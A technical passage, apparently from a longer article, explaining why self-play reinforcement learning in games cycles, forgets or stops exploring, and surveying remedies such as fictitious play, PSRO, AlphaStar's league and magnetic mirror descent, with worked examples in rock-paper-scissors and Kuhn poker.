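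Some games don't have this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the groups kept growing as strength increased in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and in Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. A strong player of these games has to mix many strategies, so we can't expect an agent to stop cycling as it improves.

Even in Go, where the spinning top is narrow at the top, a very strong agent can lose to a much weaker one. KataGo beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversarial opponent from Wang and colleagues' study, and that opponent beats KataGo. This cycle spans almost the whole range of skill, from superhuman play nearly to the bottom. The spinning top describes games between strong players reasonably well, but it is much less informative about games against a weak opponent that exploits a specific flaw.

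### Forgetting

In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, no action beats both of the others, so an agent that learns a new counter has to give up the old one. In a richer game, different strategies often lead to different situations, and one policy could respond well to each, but the agent can still lose those responses during training.

To see why, suppose that the policy stores a separate score $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,a}}$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient as

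$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $d(s)$ measures how often play reaches the situation. $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. Once opponents abandon an old strategy, the situations it led to stop arising, $d(s)$ falls to zero, and so does the gradient. With separate scores, the agent would simply keep its old answer. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so updates from the games it still plays can overwrite that answer, and no reward signal corrects the damage.

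*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on OpenAI's agents for the team video game Dota 2, uses "strategy collapse" only to mean that an agent forgets how to play a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its latest version. As a precaution, OpenAI had its agents play 20% of their training games against past versions of themselves.

Hernandez and colleagues also trained an agent against only the later half of its history. Its checkpoints tended to beat the versions inside that moving window and lose to those just outside it, which is consistent with forgetting. However, rock-paper-scissors is so cyclic that the agent may have had to give up some old matchups to win the recent ones. An agent trained against its full history beat most of its earlier versions, which suggests that much of the loss was avoidable.

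In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods on the game Blotto, giving each the same computing budget. Self-play did worst when judged by its final agent. But when they kept every agent from the self-play run, the collection slightly outperformed two of the other three methods, so self-play had produced useful strategies that its later agents stopped using.

The amount of forgetting varies with the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) tests a language-model agent in two team contests in Minecraft. In one, where the opponent's strategy matters a lot, the agent went from an average of 3 points ahead of built-in opponents to 5.2 behind after 20 episodes of self-play. In the other, where each team can mostly ignore its rival, the agent improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 episodes. The researchers repeated each test only three times, but the contrast makes sense because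 practice against one rival does little harm if the rival hardly affects what the agent should do.

In the card game Big 2, training against old versions worked slightly worse than training against the current one. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that PPO agents trained against their current selves had win rates of 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% in three tests, while agents trained against saved checkpoints had win rates of 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The researchers think current opponents gave a sharper learning signal. These win rates don't measure exploitability, but they do show that forgetting isn't always the main problem.

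### Loss of exploration

An agent can also keep reaching a situation and still fail to learn the right action there, because the gradient contains the action's own probability. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, isolate the effect in a game with a single decision. If action $a$ earns $u(a)$ on average and the policy as a whole earns $\bar u$, the push on the action's score is

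$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,[u(a) - \bar u]$$

An action with an advantage of 1 gets a push of 0.5 if its probability is 0.5, but only 0.001 if its probability is 0.001. When an agent learns from sampled games, the less likely action gets the same push on average, but in infrequent bursts, because the agent tries it only about once in 1,000 games.

The table shows the delay for two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1.

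| Starting probability of the better action | Initial push on its score | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | about 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 540 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | about 5,060 |

Each tenfold drop in an action's probability makes its recovery take roughly ten times as long. Slow recovery does no harm while the action remains bad, but in self-play the opponent keeps changing, so an action that was useless earlier in training may now be the correct counter.

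Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. A softmax learner soon settled on heads and was slow to change to tails after the opponent switched. Its regret, which is how far its total reward fell short of the best single action in hindsight, grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Regret stayed constant for Hedge, a standard algorithm whose updates don't shrink with the action's probability.

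A bad action can even make the best one less likely. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.989 to a mediocre action worth 0, 0.01 to a bad action worth -1, and 0.001 to the best action, worth 1. The policy averages -0.009, so the mediocre action is slightly better than average. The gradient on its score is 0.989 × 0.009, or about 0.009, while the gradient on the best action's score is only about 0.001. The best action therefore keeps losing probability until the bad action has become rare. Mei and Osband (2026) show in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that escape from such near-deterministic policies can be exponentially slow.

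Policy entropy falls when the actions a policy already favours also have the highest advantages. Researchers who train language models have tried to predict the fall from the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that this kind of estimate predicted the direction of the change between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds only weak correlations, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than those used in practice. Logging a game-playing agent's entropy directly takes little compute and doesn't depend on whether the covariance estimate is reliable.

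### Lost choices

Sometimes the agent has no alternative left to explore. To study an extreme case in Kuhn poker, Kujur removed one player's option to bet halfway through training. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards. The first player may check or bet one more chip. If the first player checks and the second bets, the first must call or fold. At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand.

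In Kujur's version, calling counts as betting, so a first player who can never bet must check and then fold to any bet. In 20 runs of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best, the first player's average reward fell from -0.041 to -0.926 without the bet. When Kujur removed only the opening bet, so that the player could still call or fold, the average was -0.065. A shorter version of the study, *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, reports almost the same averages, -0.93 and -0.07, from five runs.

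Nearly all of the larger loss comes from the second player's best response to the first player's forced strategy. Against a first player who always checks and folds, the best response is to always bet, which wins one chip every hand. Kujur's learners acted at random 15% of the time, so the second player checked by accident in 7.5% of hands. Those hands went to the higher card and averaged zero, so the first player should average -0.925 chips per hand, almost exactly the measured result. The same calculation gives -0.975 with 5% random actions and -0.85 with 30%, and Kujur's measurements match both.

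Kujur acknowledges that the best response is expected and presents the sudden change in learning as the discovery. The study attributes this change to co-adaptation, but only the opponent was learning, because the restricted player had no choices and could not adapt. Two controls confirm that the opponent's learning matters. The restricted player lost only 0.141 a hand when Kujur froze the Q-learning agent that controlled both seats, and 0.228 against a fixed equilibrium opponent. The second loss is also close to the value calculated from the rules. After a check, an equilibrium opponent always bets a king, never bets a queen and bets a jack a third of the time, which earns 2/9, or about 0.222, a hand against a player who always folds.

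The protective effect of "one remaining decision" also has a simpler explanation. Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which the first player never makes an opening bet, so removing that bet does no harm if the player then calls and folds correctly. The experiment preserved the decision that mattered most, so it does not show that any single remaining decision would protect a player. In a larger game, a player left with one useful decision could still have many weaknesses.

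PPO and REINFORCE seemed to resist the collapse. The restricted player averaged -0.500 with them, which Kujur credits to their softmax policies. But an opponent who decides whether to bet by tossing a coin would win exactly that amount. The opponent may not have learned to exploit the restriction, as softmax learners are slow to adopt unlikely actions.

In Kujur's study, the restricted player's average reward fell as the opponent pool grew, from -0.275 with three policies to -0.418 with five and -0.598 with 15. This contradicts Kujur's claim that larger pools steadily improve the reward, although all three results are better than the -0.927 from ordinary self-play. The decline would be expected if a larger pool brings the opponent closer to its best response, because the restricted game has an equilibrium value of -1. Changing the opponent pool cannot restore the player's missing action.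 When Kujur restored it, the player's reward recovered within about four episodes.

Designers rarely remove actions during training, but a policy that has become deterministic is almost as easy for an opponent to target as one whose other actions have been removed. More exploration can revive an unlikely action, but adding a missing one requires changing the game or the agent's controls.

### Telling the causes apart

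After ruling out implementation faults, researchers can distinguish most cases by checking the agent's results against old checkpoints, its entropy, and what happens when one side stops learning.

| Cause | Old checkpoints | Entropy | Freezing one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Wins and losses alternate with checkpoint age | May swing or stay low | The circling stops, but a new counter can beat the result |
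| Forgetting | Results worsen after a checkpoint leaves training | May look normal | Practice against the frozen checkpoint restores the skill |
| Loss of exploration | May look normal if no checkpoint uses the missing counter | Near zero before the failure appears | The agent improves far more slowly than a fresh learner |
| Lost choices | Results drop when the restriction begins | Zero wherever only one action is legal | The loss shrinks if the opponent cannot learn to punish the restriction |

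Cycling and forgetting are the easiest causes to confuse, since both make an agent lose to earlier versions of itself. Researchers can help tell them apart by freezing an old checkpoint that beats the agent, then training the agent against both that checkpoint and its current opponent. If the agent learns to beat both, forgetting was probably the cause. If it gets worse against one whenever it improves against the other, the strategies probably form a cycle.

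One test for lost exploration is to freeze the current opponent and train two learners against it: the existing agent and a new one that starts with a high-entropy policy. If the new learner finds a winning reply that the existing agent keeps missing, the existing agent's policy is probably stuck. Average entropy can hide this, because a policy may vary its actions in common situations but always choose the same action in the one that an opponent exploits. Logging action probabilities at a fixed set of important positions makes the problem easier to see. Listing the legal actions at each position also shows whether the agent had more than one to choose from.

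## Training against a wider set of opponents

Ordinary self-play trains an agent against its latest version, so the agent gets no practice against strategies that version no longer uses. The oldest remedies store earlier policies in a pool and train the agent against a mixture of them. Singh's remedy of mixing in a random player was a minimal version of this. Fuller methods differ in which policies they store and how often the agent plays each one.

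### Fictitious play

Fictitious play dates from 1951. In each round, every player finds a best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far, then adds that response to its own average. If $\bar\pi_k$ is a player's average policy after $k$ rounds and $\beta$ is its new best response,

$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\beta$$

In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. The table shows the process in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and, if two moves are equally good, switch to the one they weren't just playing.

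| Round | Move added | Average of rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 7 | Rock | 2/7, 2/7, 3/7 | 1/7 |
| 10 | Paper | 4/10, 3/10, 3/10 | 1/10 |

After $k$ rounds, the average policy's exploitability is $1/k$, though it falls more slowly with other ways of breaking ties. The individual best responses keep cycling through the three moves, and each one is as exploitable as always playing rock. Only the average improves, so it is the policy to deploy.

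### Neural fictitious self-play

In a large game, no table can hold the average policy, and no exact calculation can find the best response. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced each with a neural network. Their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), works as follows:

1. At the start of each game, the agent chooses which network to play with. It uses the best-response network in 10% of games and the average network in the rest.
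2. It stores what happened in a first memory, which holds only recent play, and trains the best-response network on it with Q-learning.
3. If it was using the best-response network, it also stores its own choices in a second memory.
4. It trains the average network to imitate the choices in the second memory.

The agent has to use the best-response network some of the time, because otherwise the average network would have nothing to imitate. The second memory keeps a random sample of the agent's whole history, so early and late best responses count equally. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent choices, training diverged.

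In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Ordinary deep Q-learning produced a highly exploitable policy, and even the average of its past policies did not approach equilibrium. The researchers attribute this to deep Q-learning's training data, which came from a narrow set of situations that shifted abruptly as the policy changed. By contrast, NFSP's opponents mostly play their average policies, which change more slowly as training continues.

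They also trained NFSP on limit Texas hold'em and played it against the top three programs from a 2014 competition. It lost to them by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand, far less than the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. These matches do not measure its exploitability. In them, NFSP always chose its average network's most likely action, which is risky in poker.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) extends the method to games with continuous actions, such as steering. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, so that one policy can represent several distinct good responses. Karthikeyan and Pant report that it converged up to three times as fast as standard reinforcement learning methods in simulated racing and pursuit-style games.

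### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, however bad the early ones were. The double oracle algorithm, from 2003, calculates the weights instead. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single moves to whole trained policies and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO repeats four steps:

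1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table. Treat the choice of a stored policy as a single move, and find a Nash equilibrium of that small game. The solution gives each stored policy a weight.
3. Freeze the pool and train a new policy by reinforcement learning, drawing its opponent for each game according to those weights.
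4. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 1.

The process can stop when the best response to the solution does no better than the solution itself. If that best response is exact, no policy inside or outside the pool can do better, so the solution is an equilibrium of the full game.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens before then. The pool starts with rock alone, and every best response is exact.

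| Pool | Solution of the payoff table | Best response | Exploitability of the solution | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No move gains | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper is a perfect solution to the second table, because paper beats rock. The table doesn't include scissors, so it can't show that paper is vulnerable. Exploitability stays at 1 until scissors is added, then drops to 0. An equilibrium over an incomplete pool therefore gives no guarantee against strategies outside the pool, even if only one is missing. Exploitability can also stay flat while the pool improves, as it does here when the second pool comes within one move of a complete solution.

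The last column shows that the second pool contains a mixture of strategies better than the pool's own solution. A player who mixes one part rock with two parts paper loses only 1/3 to a best response. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges a pool by its population exploitability, the smallest such loss that any mixture of its strategies can achieve. This value can never rise when the pool grows, because every old mixture is still available. The exploitability of the pool's own solution can rise, and in the worst case it does so until the final round, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

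Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the slow progress in rock-paper-scissors can happen in games of any size. For any rule that chooses weights using only the pool's own payoff table, and for every $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which the rule either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all $N$ strategies to the pool first. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only a few strategies, and a rule with access to the full game's payoffs could find it in a few rounds.

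The researchers' method trains several candidates against different mixtures of the pool. Full payoffs are not available in practice, so it estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate. They report lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO for the same number of training games.

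Lanctot and colleagues point out that equilibrium weights can also leave some policies out of training. In the second row of the table, the new policy trains only against paper, since rock has zero weight. Scissors always loses to rock, but in a richer game, a policy trained against both opponents could have learned to beat both. They therefore give each of the $m$ policies in the pool a minimum probability of $\gamma/m$. In Leduc, $\gamma = 0.4$ worked best, which would give each member of a ten-policy pool at least 4% of the games.

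One test of the approach used laser tag, a game in which two players score by hitting each other with light beams. In cross-play, agents trained without a pool of opponents lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their combined score on three maps. A parallel form of PSRO, which trains ten levels of policy at once, each against the levels below it, reduced those losses to 5.5%, 8% and 15%.

The poker results were more mixed. In Leduc, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first, but NFSP's ended lower. A PSRO agent draws one policy at the start of a game and plays it to the end, whereas NFSP learns how to randomise at each decision. The researchers think randomising at each decision matters late in a hand. PSRO won more than NFSP against weak fixed opponents. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's guarantees don't hold beyond two-player zero-sum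 games.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known opponent pool is the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Every agent in the league began as a network trained to imitate human games. Frozen copies of the agents then joined the league as players, and by the end it had almost 900 players.

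The league had 12 learning agents in three roles. Only the main agents were meant to become good all-round players.

| Role | Trains against | A copy joins the league | Returns to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), and past players that it can no longer beat or that exploited main agents (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
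| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with practice against their past versions while it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter (6) | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

When an agent plays past opponents, its win rates decide how often it meets each one. If it beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

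$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the available opponents. The usual choice is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as $p$ grows. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength. The table gives the resulting shares for three opponents, with $p = 2$ as an example.

| Agent's win rate | Equal weights | Hardest first | Similar strength |
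|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

If all opponents were weighted equally, an agent could keep losing to one rare exploiter and still have a high average win rate. When opponents are weighted by difficulty, the agent plays that exploiter often until it learns to win.

The researchers tested these choices in a smaller setting with one map and one match-up. To detect forgetting, they measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

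| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The half-and-half mixture does well on both Elo and forgetting. Ordinary self-play reaches almost as high an Elo, but its agents forget far more. Training only against past versions prevents much of the forgetting but produces much weaker agents in the same number of steps.

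Adding main exploiters to the half-and-half mixture raised Elo further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared the three leagues using the least exploitable mixture of players from each. The leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62%.

These gains may be somewhat inflated. The opponents used to calculate Elo included 20 league exploiters from the full league's training run, so the test may have favoured agents that had trained with such exploiters. A league with exploiters also trains more agents, so some of the improvement could come from the extra computation.

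Human data mattered even more than the league's design, and it supplied much of the variety in AlphaStar's training. Without it, the agent's Elo was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1,020, adding a penalty for straying from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following build orders sampled from human games raised it to 1,540.

AlphaStar's human opponents did not know they were facing it and could not study it over repeated games, so its ranking against them doesn't show that the league removed its weaknesses. The league-trained agents in FightLadder still lost to exploiters almost every time.

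### Rewarding difference

A pool of near-identical policies adds cost without adding much practice. Some methods therefore pay each new policy for being different. If $u(\pi, \sigma)$ is the new policy's average return against the weighted pool $\sigma$, and $d$ measures how far it differs from existing members, training maximises

$$u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda\, d(\pi, \text{pool})$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly policies are rewarded for being different. If it is too high, the pool fills with policies that are unusual but bad. Choosing $d$ is harder, and Bighashdel and colleagues divide the options into two groups.

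Behavioural measures compare what policies do, such as which situations they reach and which actions they take there. They can reward differences that don't matter. Two Go programs that play mirror images of the same opening behave differently, but an opponent who can beat one can beat the other by reflecting every move.

Response measures compare results against the existing pool, so they ignore harmless variation, but they can miss a difference that doesn't show up against that pool. Suppose the pool contains only rock. A player who chooses between paper and scissors by coin toss averages zero against it, as does another rock player. A response measure would treat the two as duplicates, although only the coin-tosser adds anything new.

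Many of these measures try to widen the range of results that the pool can produce. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, Yao and colleagues objected in 2023 that a wider range does not necessarily bring the pool closer to equilibrium. Yao and colleagues instead reward policies that no mixture of existing members can reproduce, which has a clearer link to population exploitability. A policy can still be new in this sense but useless, for example if it resigns on a move where no other member does.

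A more practical definition is that two opponents differ if they do well against different rivals. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) play every candidate against the previous generation of opponents and rank those opponents by how hard they are for each candidate to beat. They group candidates with similar rankings and keep the strongest from each group. In Pong and two pursuit games, choosing opponents from tournament results gave better and more varied strategies than choosing them by behaviour. One of their diversity measures rests on the same idea as the ranking method, so it may favour that method. The tournament also adds computation, since playing 400 candidates against 20 previous opponents takes 8,000 match-ups per generation.

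### Choosing and paying for a pool

The useful size of a pool depends on the game, but each addition usually helps less than the one before. On the hardest laser tag map, Lanctot and colleagues' agents lost 25% of their score with unfamiliar opponents after training with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten, so doubling the number of policies from five levels to ten brought almost no benefit. It makes sense to grow a pool until new members stop improving results against outside opponents, and then to consider whether the members are too similar.

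AlphaStar's results support playing a substantial share of games against the current opponent and weighting the rest towards past opponents that still beat the agent. Equal weights are simpler and need no payoff table. Equilibrium weights concentrate training on the strongest mixture, but the other members need a minimum probability of being chosen. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the code that chooses PSRO's weights, keeping the versions that lowered exploitability in four small games (*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*). The evolved code competed well with human designs across 18 games, but a simplified version did better on games outside the training set. These tests all used exact best responses, so they do not show how well the rules work with badly trained ones.

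A new policy should join the pool when it has learned something the pool lacks. AlphaStar's exploiters had to win 70% of their games or reach a time limit before joining. Adding policies on a fixed schedule is easier but fills the pool with near-copies if the agent is changing slowly. A high win-rate threshold without a time limit could stop the pool from growing.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games played to fill payoff tables as PSRO's main computational bottleneck. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 games. At that precision, adding one policy to a pool of 100 takes about 250,000 games before any further training. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 entries in a two-player game and a million in a three-player game.

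Training the best responses can take even more computation. AlphaStar used 32 specialised processors for each of its 12 agents for 44 days, or about 17,000 processor-days. Bighashdel and colleagues list several ways to reduce this, including starting each new policy from an existing one, training several at once and storing the whole pool in one shared network. Starting from an existing policy and sharing a network both reuse skills that every policy needs, but policies that share a starting point may also share its weaknesses.

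Training a pool of policies also means deciding what to deploy. In laser tag, the newest policy alone lost 15%, 27% and 12% of its score with unfamiliar opponents on three maps, while the weighted mixture lost 5.5%, 8% and 15%. Another option is to choose a policy during play. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) finds that identifying the opponent and then using the policy trained to beat it works less well than learning by trial and error which policy to use, even when identification improves.

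### How a pool fails

A pool can train an agent only against the strategies it contains. Vinyals and colleagues give an example from StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will win less often when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them clumsily. Learning to use them well takes a precise sequence of thousands of actions, so the best-response step may never produce an air strategy, even if a good one would beat the whole pool. More rounds of the same training won't necessarily help. AlphaStar's designers supplied such strategies through human games.

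Undertrained best responses cause a related failure. In the earlier pool of rock and paper, the solution is always paper. If the learner starts as a copy of the paper policy, almost never tries scissors, and stops training too soon, it returns another paper policy, which gains nothing against the solution. PSRO's stopping test then passes, although exploitability is still 1. Bighashdel and colleagues call a result a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" when nobody has managed to improve on it with the available computation.

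Random mistakes are less damaging. Heinrich and Silver added them to the best responses in fictitious play, and exploitability was higher with more noise but kept falling at every noise level they tried. Random mistakes affect all strategies to some degree, but a learner that never finds scissors makes the same mistake every round, so averaging cannot remove it.

*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to train a StarCraft league with less computation than DeepMind used. Training the exploiters fully took more than 10 days per period and left the league with too few players. Exploiters trained for less time could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. A main agent that beats such exploiters may look robust only because they are weak.

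Some recent systems use a language model to write the best response as a program, which might find strategies that trial and error would miss. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the model's programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors had an exploitability of 614 when the model received no information about its opponents. The best version received that information, refined its programs over many attempts, and reached 25. The researchers warn that showing the model only one opponent can produce a program that beats that opponent but few others. *COvolve* (2026) applies the PSRO loop to a contest between agents' policies and the environments that test them, both written by a language model.

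The best check on a pool of opponents is an exploiter trained outside it, preferably from a fresh network and with a different learning method. If the exploiter beats the agent, adding it to the pool gives the agent a chance to learn the missing defence. Training a pool takes a lot of compute, and Rudolph and colleagues found that NFSP and PSRO did not beat well-tuned policy gradients in their tests, so it is worth trying changes to the learning rule first.

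## Changing the learning rule so that self-play settles

Training against a pool of opponents is one way to stop self-play from cycling. Another is regularisation, which keeps the current copy as the only opponent but adds a penalty to the update, so that two copies learning from each other settle on a stable policy.

### Magnetic mirror descent

The rule that makes this easiest to see is magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023. If $q(a)$ is the average return from action $a$ against the current opponent, the next policy is

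$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)\right]$$

The KL divergence $\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, with natural logarithms, measures how far one policy is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The first term in the brackets favours actions that score well. The second penalises distance from a reference policy $\rho$, with weight $\alpha$. The third penalises distance from the current policy $\pi_t$, which limits the size of each update. A larger step size $\eta$ allows larger updates.

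If the reference policy is uniform over $n$ actions, $\text{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ equals $\log n$ minus the policy's entropy. Penalising this divergence therefore has the same effect as adding an entropy bonus, which most policy gradient software offers as an option.

The maximum has a closed form. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$ for every action:

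$$q(a) - \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} + 1\right] - \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_t(a)} + 1\right] = \lambda$$

Collecting the terms in $\log \pi(a)$ and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is Hedge, the algorithm that adapted quickly in Hennes and colleagues' matching-pennies experiment. Hedge multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta q(a)}$ however unlikely the action is, so a neglected action can recover quickly. A neural network only approximates this update through gradient steps, so recovery can still be somewhat slow in practice.

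Consider one step in rock-paper-scissors from the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with $\eta = 1$. Against a copy of itself, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.25 and scissors earns -0.25. Without the reference penalty, the new weights are

- rock: $0.5 \times e^{0} = 0.5$
- paper: $0.25 \times e^{0.25} = 0.321$
- scissors: $0.25 \times e^{-0.25} = 0.195$

Dividing by their sum, 1.016, gives (0.492, 0.316, 0.192). An opponent who always plays paper now wins 0.492 - 0.192 = 0.30 a game, up from 0.25, so the policy has become more exploitable.

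With $\alpha = 1$ and a uniform reference, the exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ is one half, and the reference multiplies every weight by the same amount. The new policy is therefore proportional to the square roots of the weights above. It is (0.412, 0.330, 0.257), with an exploitability of 0.155. Repeating the two updates gives the following results.

| Step | Exploitability without the reference penalty | With $\alpha = 1$ |
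|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.018 |

Without the penalty, exploitability dips partway through training, but the policy moves further from equilibrium at every step. Each update increases $\text{KL}(u, \pi_t)$ by $\log Z$, where $u$ is uniform play, the equilibrium, and $Z = \sum_a \pi_t(a)e^{\eta q(a)}$ is the sum of the weights. A policy's average payoff against a copy of itself is zero, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $Z$ is at least 1. It equals 1 only at equilibrium. This holds for any step size, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but cannot stop it, whereas the reference penalty turns it inwards.

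### Removing the bias

In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform reference happens to be the equilibrium. In most games it isn't, and a constant penalty leaves the policy somewhere between the two. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the closed form shows where the updates stop:

$$\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$$

When rounds involving paper count double, rock-paper-scissors has its equilibrium at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). For this game, the table shows where MMD settles with a uniform reference, the largest step size at which a policy near that point still moves towards it, and the number of steps needed to halve the remaining distance at the best step size.

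| $\alpha$ | Resting policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability | Largest stable step size | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306, 0.267, 0.427 | 0.23 | No limit | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.386, 0.201, 0.413 | 0.017 | 0.25 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.399, 0.200, 0.401 | 0.0014 | 0.025 | 11,000 |

A weak penalty leaves little bias but requires a very large number of small steps. If $\alpha$ shrinks while $\eta$ stays at 1, the policy starts spiralling outwards again. The natural solution is to start with a strong penalty and large steps, which bring the policy close to equilibrium quickly, and then reduce both together.

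Another way to remove the bias is to keep the penalty strong but move the reference. The learner first settles near the reference, then adopts the resulting policy as its new reference and repeats. If the policy settles exactly on its reference and still gives every action some probability, it is an equilibrium, because the penalty is zero and all actions do equally well. In the double-paper game with $\alpha = 1$, exploitability is 0.33 for the uniform reference, 0.23 after one round and 0.08 after two. It rises to 0.11 after the third because the policy overshoots, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy falls in all three rounds.

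### DeepNash

DeepMind used the moving reference in DeepNash, its 2022 agent for Stratego. In this board game, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Zhang and colleagues give an estimate of $10^{535}$ possible game states.

The underlying method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps. It adds a penalty to the game for straying from a reference policy, lets self-play converge in the changed game, and then uses the solution as the next reference. DeepNash carried out the second step with a neural network and the learning rule from Hennes and colleagues' *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the three steps in plain terms.

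Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. This result showed that regularised self-play could work in a huge game without a league, but it did not show that an agent could consistently beat the best human players. Training DeepNash also took a lot of compute.

### The comparison with pools and regret methods

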